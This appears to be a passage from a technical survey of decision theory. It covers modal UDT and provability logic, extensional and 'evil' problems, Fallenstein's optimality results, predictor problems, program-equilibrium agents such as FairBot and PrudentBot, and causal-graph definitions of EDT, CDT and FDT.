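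### Extensional problems

A problem is extensional if any two agents that take the same action get the same outcome, whatever their reasoning. In symbols, this is

(a ↔ b) → (P(a) ↔ P(b))

where a ↔ b means that the two agents' actions match and P(a) ↔ P(b) means that their outcomes match. Fallenstein calls a problem provably extensional if GL proves this formula.

The quickest check is to see whether the agent's letter appears inside a modal box (□). If it never does, the formula follows from ordinary propositional logic and the problem passes. Slepnev's version of Newcomb's problem passes because each prize depends on A or ¬A outside any □. Counterfactual mugging passes when we write it as H ↔ A and T ↔ A. Slepnev's driver also passes if we count his whole policy as his action.

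Suppose instead that the predictor in Newcomb's problem fills box B only if PA proves that the agent takes one box, so that the $1,000,000 depends on □a. Compare an agent that always takes one box, represented by ⊤, with an agent that takes one box if and only if PA is consistent, represented by ¬□⊥. PA is consistent, so both agents take one box. But PA proves ⊤ and can't prove its own consistency, so only the first agent gets the $1,000,000. The two agents do the same thing and get different amounts, so the problem isn't extensional.

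This failure is consistent with GL's substitution rule, which lets us replace one sentence with another anywhere, even inside a box, if GL proves that the two are equivalent. The rule doesn't apply to ⊤ and ¬□⊥ because, although both are true, GL doesn't prove that they are equivalent. Extensionality is stronger because it requires the outcomes to match whenever the actions do, even if nobody can prove that the actions match.

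A letter inside a box suggests that a problem may not be extensional, but doesn't guarantee it. For example, a prize that depended on □(a → a) would go to everyone, so the problem would still be extensional.

### Problems that simulate a particular theory

A sensible theory can still lose on a problem that passes this check. In *Problematic Problems for TDT* (2012), the LessWrong user drnickbone describes a version of Newcomb's problem in which Omega simulates a TDT agent facing the same problem, rather than predicting the person who is choosing. Omega puts $1,000,000 in box B if the simulated agent takes one box. A TDT agent reasons that its choice must match the simulated one, so it takes one box and gets $1,000,000. Anyone else can work out that the simulated agent took one box, take both boxes, and get $1,001,000. If box A held almost $1,000,000, they would get almost twice as much as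 the TDT agent.

The payoff depends only on which boxes the agent takes, so drnickbone considers the problem at least as fair as Newcomb's. In a plainly discriminatory problem, by contrast, Omega would leave box B empty for anyone who runs TDT, whatever they choose.

Randomizing doesn't help. In another of drnickbone's problems, the agent may take one of ten numbered boxes. Omega has put $1,000,000 in the box it calculated a TDT agent is least likely to take, choosing the lowest number if there is a tie. The best a TDT agent can do is pick each box with probability 1/10. The money is then in box 1, so the TDT agent has a 10% chance of getting it, while everyone else can take box 1. Adding more boxes can make the TDT agent's chance as small as we like.

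Some commenters on the post object that TDT agents face a different problem from everyone else, because other agents know that they aren't the one in the simulation. One commenter imagines TDT-prime, an agent identical to TDT except for an irrelevant difference, such as a comment in its source code. TDT-prime could recognize that it wasn't the simulated agent and take both boxes. In reply, drnickbone points out that agents which separate themselves from near-copies so readily might also refuse to cooperate with them in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each variant would also have its own problem, in which Omega simulates that exact variant.

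Another commenter describes a version that doesn't single out TDT. Omega tosses a coin to decide whether to simulate a CDT agent or a TDT agent, then fills box B if the simulated agent takes one box. Only the TDT agent does, so box B is full half the time. A real TDT agent takes one box and averages $500,000, while a real CDT agent takes both and averages $501,000. But TDT agents couldn't gain by copying CDT, because if they also took both boxes, box B would always be empty and everyone would get $1,000.

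### The evil problem

Fallenstein turned drnickbone's argument into a proof that applies to every theory definable in GL. For any such theory T, there is an "evil" problem in which an agent gets the second-best outcome if it does what T would do on that same problem, and the best outcome if it does anything else.

Suppose the agent has to press a left or a right button and may win a prize. Let a be true if the agent presses left, let G be true if it wins, and let B be true if T presses left on this problem. Then

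G ↔ ¬(a ↔ B)

We can work out B first and then put it into the problem, even though B depends on the problem and the problem contains B. When T itself is playing, a is the same as B, so G reduces to ¬(B ↔ B), which is false. So B is whatever T does when PA can prove that it won't win.

B is now a fixed sentence that doesn't mention a. B may contain boxes, but a appears only outside them, so the problem is extensional. T gets nothing because its action is B, and an agent that presses the other button wins.

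Modal UDT is no exception. Suppose it tests the left button first. If we put ⊥ in place of the desired outcome in its search formula, we get

B ↔ □¬B ∨ ¬□B

Modal UDT follows this formula in Newcomb's problem, where the solution is true but PA can't prove it. So modal UDT presses left, and an agent that always presses right wins.

| Theory the problem targets | What the theory does | Left button | Right button |
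|---|---|---|---|
| Always press left | presses left, provably | nothing | prize |
| Always press right | presses right, provably | prize | nothing |
| Modal UDT using PA | presses left, but PA can't prove it | nothing | prize |

Modal UDT wins the problem that targets the always-left agent, because PA proves that the right button pays. The right button also pays in the problem that targets modal UDT, but PA can't prove it, so modal UDT loses. Extensionality guarantees that every agent gets the same payoff for the same action, but not that every agent can work out what the payoffs are. The commenters who complained that TDT agents lack information that other agents have were right, but the problem still meets the definition.

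The trick with the source-code comment doesn't work in GL. A copy of modal UDT with a comment in its code has the same formula and faces the same equation, so GL proves that it presses the same button as the original.

Whether losing an evil problem counts as a mistake depends on the comparison. If we use a logical counterfactual and imagine T pressing the other button, we also have to change B, and T still gets nothing. T does badly only if we compare it with a different agent in its place. The theorem below uses this harsher comparison.

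### Does the winner just think for longer?

One commenter replied to Fallenstein that rivals like these win by a computational trick. The rival has to work out what the UDT agent does before it can beat it, so it needs to think for longer, and its win is no more surprising than an agent with 11 years to think doing better than one with 10. The UDT agent could do equally well if someone told it what its rival had decided, so the rival wins only because it knows something the UDT agent doesn't, not because it is wiser.

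This explains how a reasoning agent could win, although in GL its advantage has to come from stronger axioms, because modal UDT already has a halting oracle and unlimited time. But an agent that always presses right also beats modal UDT on its evil problem without reasoning at all, so an agent doesn't need more thought or knowledge than modal UDT to beat it. This is no reason to adopt such an agent, because it loses whenever pressing left is the better choice.

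Learning the rival's decision doesn't always help either. The same commenter mentions a version of Newcomb's problem in which box B is full if a UDT agent would take one box after being told that a CDT agent takes both. The UDT agent hears this and still takes one box, because otherwise box B would be empty. It gets $1,000,000 and the CDT agent gets $1,001,000.

### The optimality theorem

If the only obstacle in an extensional problem is working out the payoffs, an agent with strong enough axioms should be able to work them out. Fallenstein proved that for every provably extensional problem, there is a true sentence φ such that modal UDT gets the best outcome available to any agent if it searches for proofs in PA with φ as an extra axiom.

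GL has no separate box for the extended system, but it doesn't need one. PA with φ proves X exactly when PA proves φ → X, so we can replace □X with □(φ → X) throughout the agent's rule. The proof then goes as follows:

1. For each action, consider an agent that always takes it, and record the outcome it gets. Because the problem is extensional, every other agent that takes that action gets the same outcome. The best outcome in this table is therefore the best that any agent can get. Call it the top outcome.
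2. Let φ be the sentence that states the whole table. It is true, though PA may not be able to prove it.
3. Take the earliest action in the search order that leads to the top outcome, and call it the target action. If modal UDT takes it, its action matches that of an agent that always does so. By extensionality their outcomes match too, and φ states that this outcome is the top one. So PA with φ proves that the target action leads to the top outcome, and the search stops there unless it has already stopped.
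4. Suppose the search had already stopped, at a proof that some action leads to some outcome. The agent would take that action. PA with φ proves only truths, so the agent would get that outcome. The outcome can't be better than the top one, because no agent can get anything better. If it were the top outcome, the action would be an earlier one that leads to it, but the target action is the earliest. So the search hasn't already stopped.

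The proof needs extensionality in step 3. Without it, modal UDT couldn't infer its own outcome from the outcome of an agent that always takes the target action. In step 4, a misleading proof would make the agent take an action and get an outcome that the table rules out. Best-first search prevented spurious implications in the same way in the problem with the $5 and $10 notes.

In the table for modal UDT's evil problem, the left button gives nothing and the right button gives the prize. Modal UDT with this table as an axiom presses right and wins, because the problem is still designed against the version that uses only PA.

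### Replacing the answer sheet

The theorem would be less interesting if φ always had to list the payoffs, because the tester would be giving the agent the answers. *Improving the modal UDT optimality result*, also by Fallenstein, proves a version that a commenter suggested. In this version, modal UDT does at least as well as any rival theory on any provably extensional problem, provided that modal UDT's axioms are true and prove both what the rival does and what outcome it gets.

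The proof is similar. By extensionality, the axioms also prove that modal UDT would get the rival's outcome by taking the rival's action. The search stops at that action-outcome pair, unless it has already found a pair with an outcome at least as good.

The axioms have to prove the rival's outcome as well as its action, which is why the version of Newcomb's problem with the informed UDT agent isn't a counterexample. The UDT agent knows that the CDT agent takes both boxes. But if it could also prove that the CDT agent gets $1,001,000, it would take both boxes itself. Box B would then be empty, so the agent would have proved something false.

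A comment on the same post reports a further simplification, which Fallenstein worked out with Marcello Herreshoff. The extra axiom doesn't have to mention the problem or the rival. It can have the form ¬□ⁿ⊥, where □ⁿ⊥ is ⊥ with n boxes in front of it. ¬□⊥ means that PA is consistent, and ¬□□⊥ means that PA doesn't prove itself inconsistent. Each further box makes the axiom stronger, and all these axioms are true.

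The levels we used to solve fixed points show why such an axiom is enough. The sentence □ⁿ⊥ is true at every level below n and false from level n upwards, so assuming ¬□ⁿ⊥ means ignoring the levels below n. If a sentence has no free letters, its truth value stops changing at some level. Once n reaches that level, PA with ¬□ⁿ⊥ proves the sentence if it is true and refutes it if it is false. Every entry in the payoff table is a sentence of this kind, so with a large enough n, the agent can prove the whole table for itself.

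Modal UDT's evil problem needs n = 2, because B is false at level 1 and true at every higher level. Modal UDT with the axiom ¬□□⊥ can prove that its PA-only version presses left, so it presses right and wins.

According to the comments on the post, the result should also hold for agents that use the explicit chicken rule. Kenny Easwaran, Soares and Fallenstein had already proved a similar result for UDT agents that search only proofs of bounded length. Those agents are more realistic, but the proof is more complicated.

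### The axiom comes after the problem

In all these versions, the axiom is chosen after the problem is fixed. The theorem doesn't provide one axiom that works for every extensional problem, and the evil problems show that no single choice of n works for all of these problems.

For example, modal UDT with the axiom ¬□□⊥ has an evil problem of its own. If C is true when this agent presses left on that problem, then

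C ↔ □(¬□□⊥ → ¬C) ∨ ¬□(¬□□⊥ → C)

Working level by level, we find that C is true at levels 0, 1 and 2, false at level 3, and true from level 4 onwards. So the agent presses left and loses. It would have needed the axiom with n = 4 to win, but an agent with that axiom loses a further evil problem, and so on. For any finite list of extensional problems, we can find an n large enough for all of them, but the list can't include the evil problem for the agent that uses that n.

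So if modal UDT loses an extensional problem, the loss alone is weak evidence against its search method, because the same method would have won with a stronger axiom. The theorem is much less reassuring to a builder who must choose an agent's axioms before knowing what problems it will face. A large n covers every extensional problem whose payoffs settle by level n, but the builder may not know whether the agent's next problem is one of them.

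### Why an optimal agent has to play chicken

The theorem leaves open whether a quite different procedure could also be optimal. Benson-Tilsen argues that no such procedure could be optimal in very simple worlds, which look up the agent's action in an explicit table and pay the listed amount. PA can prove what the table lists for each action, so the agent needs no extra axioms. Payoffs can be arbitrarily large, so there is no best outcome from which the agent could search down.

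The agent learns about the world by asking an oracle whether PA proves that a given action leads to a given payoff. If PA proves that the agent doesn't take some action, the oracle answers yes for every payoff of that action. Benson-Tilsen shows how to work out what any such agent does:

1. Suppose the oracle answers yes to every question about every action, and see which action the agent would take.
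2. Correct the answers for that action, so that the oracle confirms only its true payoff. See which action the agent would take now.
3. Keep going until the agent picks an action whose answers are already correct. This is the action it really takes.

With the $5 and $10 notes again, the agent might take the $5 note when the oracle answers yes to everything. We then correct the answers for the $5 note, so the oracle confirms only $5 for it but still confirms every payoff for the $10 note. If the agent takes the $5 note again, the procedure ends and the agent gets $5. The same would happen if the other note were worth $1,000, since the procedure ends before it reaches that note's payoff. This happens because of Löb's theorem, as it did with the earlier agent that settled for the $5 note.

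The agent can avoid this only by taking the $10 note when the oracle confirms every payoff for it, which means playing chicken. We then correct the answers for that note too, and the agent can compare $5 with $10. The same reasoning applies to any action the agent doesn't play chicken with, because we can make that action's payoff the largest without changing what the agent does. An agent that is optimal in all these worlds must therefore play chicken with every action and then take the one with the highest payoff. Such agents can differ only in the order in which they check the actions.

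The proof assumes that the agent reaches a decision for every pattern of answers the procedure might consider. Benson-Tilsen acknowledges that an agent that ran forever on a pattern that never occurs might also be optimal. More seriously, the analysis doesn't extend to worlds with a second agent that has its own oracle. PA can't prove its own consistency, so it can't rule out that the second agent's oracle answers yes to everything. PA may then be unable to prove what the second agent will do, or what any of the first agent's actions would lead to.

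## Handling problems that contain a prediction of the agent

Slepnev's formula for Newcomb's problem, P ↔ A, makes the predictor right by definition and leaves out how it makes the prediction. A tester who wants the predictor to work out its answer can write P ↔ □A instead, as in the version of the problem that failed the test for extensionality.

A problem "runs" the agent if its formulas use A, and "predicts" the agent if they use □A. A predictor that relies on □A never mistakes a two-boxer for a one-boxer, but it can fail to recognize a one-boxer. Problems that predict the agent need not be extensional, so the optimality theorem doesn't cover them.

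### Newcomb's problem with a predictor that needs a proof

The following calculation is this report's own. Keep B1 ↔ ¬A for the $1,000 and B2 ↔ P for the $1,000,000, but let P ↔ □A. Modal UDT goes through the outcomes from best to worst and tests one-boxing before two-boxing each time. The implications it tries to prove simplify to these:

| Outcome | To take one box, PA must prove | To take both boxes, PA must prove |
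|---|---|---|
| $1,001,000 | ¬A | A ∨ □A |
| $1,000,000 | A → □A | A |
| $1,000 | ¬A | A ∨ ¬□A |
| $0 | A → ¬□A | A |

The agent checks the formulas in each row from left to right and stops at the first one that PA proves. We can find its choice with the levels we used for fixed points, where □X is true at a level if X is true at every lower level.

| Level | A | □A | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | true | true | every boxed sentence is true, so the first test succeeds |
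| 1 | false | true | A ∨ □A is true at level 0, so the agent takes both boxes |
| 2 | false | false | A ∨ □A is true at levels 0 and 1, so the agent takes both boxes |
| 3 | true | false | A → □A is true at levels 0 to 2, so the agent takes one box |
| 4 and above | default | false | every formula the agent tests is false at some lower level |

The truth values at the high levels are the actual ones, so □A is false and box B is empty. Modal UDT takes its default action, and gets $1,000 if the default is to take both boxes or nothing if it is to take one. An agent that always takes one box gets $1,000,000, because PA proves that it will take one box.

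If the agent tests two-boxing first, A is false at levels 0 and 1 and true at every higher level. The only formula in the table that PA proves is A → ¬□A, so the agent takes one box because it has proved that one-boxing gets it nothing.

A stronger axiom would fix modal UDT's failure in an extensional problem, but it doesn't help here. Suppose the agent adds ¬□ⁿ⊥ to PA. If it tests one-boxing first, it takes one box at every level up to n and both boxes at level n + 1. If it tests two-boxing first, it takes both boxes at level 0. Either way, A is false at some level, so PA can't prove A.

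Strengthening the predictor doesn't help either. A predictor that adds ¬□ᵐ⊥ to PA predicts one-boxing at every level up to m, whatever the agent does. At level m + 1, modal UDT using PA therefore finds that taking both boxes gets both prizes, so it takes both boxes. This choice prevents the predictor from ever proving that the agent takes one box.

*PA 100 cannot always predict modal UDT* describes other problems in which a much stronger proof-based predictor fails in this way. It shows that an agent with a fixed action can do better than "escalating" modal UDT, a version of the agent that moves to stronger axioms during its search. The predictor can fail because modal UDT's choice often depends on a search finding nothing, which PA may be unable to prove. The post suggests giving the predictor every true statement up to some level of logical complexity as an axiom.

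The agent may not be to blame for losing the million. If its default is to take one box, it does so, and the predictor fails to foresee this, unlike the reliable predictor in Newcomb's problem. If its default is to take both boxes, the prediction is right, and it is more reasonable to complain that the agent should have been easier to predict.

Counterfactual mugging has the same logical form, so the same calculation applies. If Omega gives the prize on heads only when PA proves that the agent pays on tails, modal UDT never gets the prize. Depending on its default action, it either refuses, for an expected value of $0, or pays, for an expected value of −$50. An agent that always pays has an expected value of $4,950.

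### Two worlds that no theory can win

Other theories share this trouble with modal UDT. Patrick LaVictoire, working with Herreshoff, found two very simple problems such that no theory definable in GL can win both. In each, the agent presses a left or a right button, and A means that it presses left.

World 1: the agent wins if and only if □A.

World 2: the agent wins if and only if □¬A.

An agent that always presses left wins in World 1, and one that always presses right wins in World 2. Now take any theory that can look at which world it is in:

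1. The theory's formula mentions the world only inside boxes.
2. At level 0 every boxed sentence is true, whatever it is about. The formula therefore has the same truth value at level 0 in both worlds.
3. To win in World 1, PA must prove that the agent presses left, so A must be true at every level, including level 0.
4. To win in World 2, PA must prove that the agent presses right, so A must be false at every level, including level 0.
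5. The theory presses the same button at level 0 in both worlds, so it can't do both.

LaVictoire's own proof reaches the same conclusion using Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, by which PA can't prove its own consistency. If PA were inconsistent, every search for a proof would succeed, and the agent would act the same way in both worlds. So if PA proved that the agent presses left in World 1 and right in World 2, it would also prove its own consistency.

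When modal UDT tests the left button first, it can press the rewarded button and still get nothing. In World 1 it presses left and PA proves that it does, so it wins. In World 2 it presses left at levels 0 and 1 and right at every higher level, so it does press right, the button that World 2 rewards. But it gets nothing because PA can't prove that it presses right.

If both worlds use the stronger axiom ¬□ᵐ⊥, the conflict only moves from level 0 to level m. Up to that level, the agent gets the prize in both worlds whatever it does, so the theory still can't distinguish the worlds, even though they require different buttons.

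With a strong enough axiom, modal UDT can solve any finite list of extensional problems. Once problems can reward □A, the provability of A, there are pairs that no axiom lets it solve. A theory that loses in World 2 may be one that wins in World 1, so a single such loss doesn't show that a better theory was available.

### When the agent misjudges an action it doesn't take

Fallenstein found a more worrying case by changing the problem of the $5 and $10 notes. The $5 note is still worth $5. The other note is worth $10 unless PA proves that the agent doesn't take it, in which case taking it gets the agent nothing. Let T mean that the agent takes the $10 note. The outcomes are then:

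$10 ↔ T ∧ ¬□¬T

$5 ↔ ¬T

$0 ↔ T ∧ □¬T

Modal UDT using PA takes the $5 note, although an agent that always takes the $10 note gets $10. The exception can't leave any agent with $0, because if PA proves that the agent doesn't take the $10 note, then it doesn't take it.

Suppose the agent tests the $10 note first. At level 0 every test succeeds, so it takes the $10 note. But □¬T is also true at level 0, so the outcome is $0. At level 1 the agent can no longer show that taking the $10 note gets $10, because that was false at level 0. T is true at every lower level, so the agent takes the $5 note, for the same reason that it takes an action PA has ruled out. At every higher level, it finds only a proof that taking the $5 note gets $5.

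So T is true only at level 0, and PA proves T → □¬T, so taking the $10 note would get the agent nothing. If the agent tests the $5 note first, T is true only at level 1, but □¬T is also true there, so PA still proves T → □¬T.

The agent evaluates "what if I took the $10 note?" by looking at every level where it takes the note. The chicken rule, which modal UDT follows implicitly, ensures that such a level always exists, because otherwise PA would prove that the agent doesn't take the note. But the agent takes it there only because PA seems to rule out doing so. This odd reason for acting doesn't affect the payoff in most problems, but it does in this one.

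A stronger axiom can help with this problem. If the agent assumes that PA is consistent and tests the $10 note first, it ignores level 0 and takes the note. But if it tests the $5 note first, no axiom of the form ¬□ⁿ⊥ will make it take the $10 note. Fallenstein points out that we can write a new version of the problem for any stronger system by making the $10 depend on what that system proves.

On its evil problem, modal UDT would still have lost if it had pressed the other button. That defence doesn't work here, because most people would say that this agent would have got $10 if it had taken the $10 note. The agent also has no warning that its reasoning has gone wrong. PA proves exactly one outcome for each action, $0 for taking the $10 note and $5 for taking the $5 note, and Fallenstein had shown that modal UDT chooses the best action by its own standards in such cases. The search works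 as intended, but it relies on a false account of what would happen if the agent took the $10 note. This is strong evidence against treating "PA proves that this action leads to this outcome" as the meaning of "this action would lead to this outcome".

### Agents that can out-compute their predictor

In all of these problems, the agent loses because of what PA can't prove about it. It can also lose by proving too much about the predictor. Drescher described a version of Newcomb's problem, Agent Simulates Predictor, in which the predictor knows the agent's decision theory and computing power but doesn't simulate the agent. The agent can simulate the predictor completely.

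The agent runs the simulation and learns the prediction. It then treats the prediction as a fact that no longer depends on its choice and takes both boxes. The predictor can foresee this without a simulation, so it leaves box B empty. An agent that the predictor could recognize as a one-boxer would get the million.

*Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* sets out two formal cases, the second following a model by Slepnev. Both use Peano arithmetic (PA) and ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. ZFC can prove that every theorem of PA is true. One party searches PA proofs of any length, while the other searches ZFC proofs only up to some large length N.

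| Omega searches | Agent searches | Agent takes | Box B |
|---|---|---|---|
| PA, any length | ZFC, up to length N | one box | full |
| ZFC, up to length N | PA, any length | both boxes | empty |

With the limited search, the agent always finishes, so PA can prove what the agent does by tracing each step. ZFC has a short proof of this, and it also proves that PA proves only truths. The agent can therefore prove that it takes one box if and only if PA proves that it does, which turns P ↔ □A back into P ↔ A. The agent then proves that taking one box gets the million, and takes one box. Omega traces the agent's steps and fills the box. Modal UDT missed the million earlier because its search has no length limit and PA can't trace it this way.

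When Omega has the limited search, its computation can instead be traced in PA. If Omega predicts one box, the agent proves that taking both gets $1,001,000, so it takes both. If Omega predicts two boxes, the agent proves that taking both gets $1,000 and finds no proof of anything better, so it again takes both. A short ZFC proof covers both cases, so Omega proves that the agent will take both boxes, and it leaves box B empty. The agent gets $1,000 instead of $1,000,000 because its own search is unlimited.

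A commenter on the post suggests that taking both boxes might be right in this second case, because PA can't prove that ZFC is consistent, so the agent has no guarantee that Omega predicts correctly. The commenter still worries that the agent proves that taking one box would get it $0, but doesn't prove that it would get $1,000,000. If the agent proved both, or neither, we could at least tell that PA doesn't give a coherent answer.

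The two results don't depend on the length limits. *Agent Simulates Predictor using Second-Level Oracles* obtains both for modal UDT with oracles. In that version, the losing agent has an oracle for PA extended with every true statement of a simple kind, such as "this search never finds anything", while Omega has only an ordinary oracle for ZFC.

A game that Soares and Fallenstein take from Slepnev has the same structure but no boxes. A human and a UDT agent each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets the number they wrote in dollars. Otherwise, neither gets anything. The human knows only that the agent is a very good predictor, so she writes 9. The agent predicts this and writes 1, since anything higher would get it nothing. The human wins $9 because she is easy to predict and can't predict the agent.

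Nesov has suggested that the agent could decide quickly, using only a small part of its computing power, so that the predictor can try to work out what it will do. Nobody has turned this into a general rule. The agent's payoff would also depend on how it reaches its decision as well as on what it decides. That makes the problem less fair than Newcomb's, though still much fairer than one that rewards agents for choosing alphabetically.

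### Programs that read each other's code

Two agents that predict each other raise both difficulties at once. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) studies one-shot games between programs that can read each other's source code. The simplest way for a program to cooperate safely is to cooperate only with exact copies of itself, but it then defects against a version of itself written slightly differently.

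They therefore consider modal agents, whose actions depend only on what can be proved about how the opponent acts against them or against simpler modal agents. One of these, FairBot, cooperates if and only if PA proves that its opponent cooperates with it. It never cooperates with a defector, since PA proves only truths. When FairBot plays itself, the sentence "FairBot cooperates" is equivalent to its own provability in PA, so by Löb's theorem PA proves it and FairBot cooperates. Löb's theorem also made the earlier agent settle for a $5 note, but here it leads to the outcome we want.

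FairBot's weakness is that it also cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that cooperates with everyone, even though defecting would earn it 3 instead of 2. Barasz and colleagues defend exploiting CooperateBot with a facetious example. Someone with a cold could regard the virus as "cooperating" because it hasn't mutated into something that would hospitalize her, but that is no reason for her to infect her friends.

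PrudentBot also checks how its opponent acts against DefectBot, which always defects. It cooperates if and only if PA proves that the opponent cooperates with it, and PA with the axiom ¬□⊥, which states that PA is consistent, proves that the opponent defects against DefectBot. The second proof needs the stronger system because PA alone can't prove that FairBot defects against DefectBot. To do so, PA would have to prove its own consistency.

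| | against CooperateBot | against DefectBot | against FairBot | against PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot | cooperates | defects | cooperates | cooperates |
| PrudentBot | defects | defects | cooperates | cooperates |

Some check of this kind is unavoidable. Barasz and colleagues prove that if a modal agent considers only how its opponent acts towards it, and provably cooperates with FairBot in PA, then it must also cooperate with CooperateBot. The agent can't distinguish the two opponents because PA proves that both cooperate with it.

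PrudentBot does well against all four opponents, but that doesn't make it optimal. An agent playing against FairBot faces a problem that contains a prediction of it, since FairBot's action depends on □A, and other opponents can use such predictions in less helpful ways. Barasz and colleagues identify three obstacles to defining an optimal modal agent.

Opponents can punish an agent for what it does elsewhere. TrollBot cooperates with an agent if and only if Peano Arithmetic proves that the agent cooperates with DefectBot. PrudentBot sensibly defects against DefectBot, so TrollBot defects against PrudentBot. More generally, if two modal agents act differently against some modal agent, then there is a modal agent that cooperates with one of them and defects against the other. So no agent can do at least as well as every rival against every opponent, unless all the rivals behave exactly as it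 does.

The restriction to modal agents excludes programs that can exploit JustBot. JustBot cooperates with any agent that provably cooperates with FairBot, whether or not that agent cooperates with JustBot. A program can therefore exploit JustBot by recognizing FairBot's code, cooperating with it and defecting against everyone else. No modal agent can do this, because JustBot and FairBot always act alike and a modal agent can't respond to differences in their code.

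The remaining obstacle is that a modal agent can look ahead only a limited number of levels. WaitFairBot acts like FairBot, but it uses PA with the axiom ¬□ᴷ⊥ and also defects at every level up to K. If a modal agent defects against DefectBot, its action against DefectBot stops changing at some level. When K is higher than that level, the agent still defects against WaitFairBot at level K, because WaitFairBot behaves exactly like DefectBot up to then. WaitFairBot needs the agent to cooperate at level K for its proof, so it never cooperates with the agent. WaitFairBot does cooperate with CooperateBot, so a sensible refusal to cooperate with DefectBot rules out mutual cooperation with some opponents that are willing to cooperate.

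Barasz and colleagues leave open whether some definition of optimality could work. They think PrudentBot may be good enough for the modal agents one would expect to meet, since TrollBot and JustBot are unlikely to arise naturally, but they have no formal way to exclude such opponents. *Modal Combat for games other than the prisoner's dilemma* extends the definition of modal agents to games with more players and more actions, where each agent also has to know which player it is. In games with several good outcomes, counterparts of FairBot and PrudentBot can turn the game into a coordination or bargaining game, but they give the players no way to agree on an outcome.

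## Running the same tests on causal graphs

Modal UDT takes "if the agent did this" to mean whatever PA can prove about the action. In Fallenstein's version of the problem with the $5 and $10 notes, that gave a false account of the action the agent didn't take. The main alternative is for the tester to specify the dependencies in a causal graph. Each node is a variable, such as the agent's action or the contents of box B, and an arrow from one node to another means that the second depends directly on the first. The arrows cannot form a loop. Each node has a table of probabilities for its value, given the values of the nodes that point to it.

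An agent can use the graph to evaluate an action in two ways. If she conditions on the action, she treats it as something she has learned, which can change her beliefs about its causes as well as its effects. If she intervenes on it, she deletes the arrows into the action, sets its value directly, and recalculates only the probabilities of its effects. Judea Pearl writes an intervention as do(Act = a).

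Yudkowsky and Soares define three theories with these operations. Let V be the payoff and x the agent's observation. Each theory picks the action a with the highest value of its formula:

EDT: E(V | Act = a, Obs = x)

CDT: E(V | do(Act = a), Obs = x)

FDT: E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a))

In the FDT formula, P stands for the agent's probabilities, G is her graph, and the node FDT(P, G, x) represents the output of her decision procedure when she observes x. The node's name refers to the graph that contains it, which is not a problem because a program can contain a complete description of itself.

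Yudkowsky and Soares would have preferred a general operator for supposing that any logical sentence is true. An agent could then calculate, for example, how likely the Riemann hypothesis would be if the twin prime conjecture were false. They don't know how to define such an operator, so they give the agent the graph instead.

### Six theories from two choices

*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* adds a node for the agent's decision rule. In a mechanised graph, every ordinary variable has an extra parent, called its mechanism, which determines how it responds to its other parents. The decision rule is the mechanism of the agent's action. Newcomb's problem has these arrows:

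Rule → Act → Payoff

Rule → Prediction mechanism → Prediction → Payoff

An EDT agent who conditions on taking one box learns about her rule, and through it about the prediction. A CDT agent cuts the arrow from Rule to Act, so she learns nothing about the prediction from her action, and she takes both boxes. An agent who intervenes on Rule changes the prediction as well as the action, so she takes one box.

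MacDermott and colleagues get six theories by combining these operations with two kinds of graph. Arrows represent ordinary causes in a physical graph, and in a logical graph they can also represent one computation's dependence on another.

| How the agent evaluates an option | Updateful | Updateless |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions on it | EDT: E(V ∣ Act = a, Obs = x) | Updateless EDT: E(V ∣ Rule = r) |
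| Intervenes in a physical graph | CDT: E(V ∣ do(Act = a), Obs = x) | Updateless CDT: E(V ∣ do(Rule = r)) |
| Intervenes in a logical graph | Updateful FDT: E(V ∣ do(Act = a), Obs = x) | FDT: E(V ∣ do(Rule = r)) |

CDT and updateful FDT have the same formula, as do updateless CDT and FDT, so any difference in their verdicts must come from the graph. The six theories give these verdicts:

| Theory | Newcomb's problem | Transparent Newcomb, box B full | Prisoner's Dilemma with a copy |
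|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | one box | two boxes | cooperate |
| CDT | two boxes | two boxes | defect |
| Updateful FDT | one box | two boxes | cooperate |
| Updateless EDT | one box | one box | cooperate |
| Updateless CDT | one box | one box | defect |
| FDT | one box | one box | cooperate |

Updateless CDT and FDT disagree only about the agent's copy. In the physical graph, which updateless CDT uses, the shared source code is a common cause of two compiled policies. Intervening on one policy is like altering one machine after its code has compiled, which leaves the other machine unchanged. FDT uses the logical graph, where intervening on the agent's policy changes how the code compiles everywhere, so an arrow runs from her policy to her copy's.

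"Updateless" covers two changes here: choosing a rule instead of an action, and not conditioning on the observation. Choosing a rule makes a difference by itself in Newcomb's problem, where the agent observes nothing useful, yet CDT takes two boxes and updateless CDT takes one. MacDermott and colleagues include this result in their table, although they suggest that it is hard to find a reasonable problem of this kind.

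### Working through the transparent problem

To represent the transparent Newcomb problem, we add an arrow from Prediction to Act, because the agent sees what the predictor has done. If the predictor were predicting the action itself, we would also need an arrow from Act to Prediction, creating a loop. The problem would then be inconsistent too, because an agent who takes one box if and only if box B is empty would make every such prediction wrong, so the predictor couldn't be 99% accurate.

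MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by making accurate predictions depend on the agent's rule, so the predictor predicts what the agent would do on seeing a full box. The right prediction for the contrary agent is that she would take both boxes, so box B is usually empty. She then takes only the empty box and gets nothing, and the prediction is still correct.

An agent who sees that box B is full and conditions on this can't learn anything more about the prediction from her action, so she takes both boxes. This is true of EDT, CDT and updateful FDT. It would also be true of an agent who intervened on her rule but still conditioned on the full box, so choosing a rule isn't enough to make her take only box B.

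An FDT agent doesn't condition on the full box. In Yudkowsky and Soares's calculation, she changes only her output for a full box and leaves open what she would do with an empty one. Let q be the probability that she would take both boxes on finding box B empty. Her options are worth:

One box when full: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × q × $1,000 = $990,000 + $10q

Both boxes when full: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × q × $1,000 = $10,010 + $990q

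One-boxing is better by at least $979,010 for any value of q. When the agent imagines taking both boxes, she imagines a world in which she would probably have seen an empty box, even though she is looking at a full one.

### What evidence could settle the arrows

The theories need different kinds of evidence. An EDT agent can watch similar agents and record what they observe, do and receive. A CDT agent needs something like a randomized trial, in which an experimenter assigns actions that the predictor can't foresee. For updateless CDT, the experimenter would assign whole decision rules.

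MacDermott and colleagues say that FDT has an "epistemic problem" because nobody can explain, even in principle, how an FDT agent could discover the logical dependencies it needs. If two programs come from one file, an experimenter could edit the file and see what both do. But Yudkowsky and Soares also want to count two calculators as logically dependent when they share no file, even if they are on different sides of the universe and were built by species that discovered arithmetic independently.

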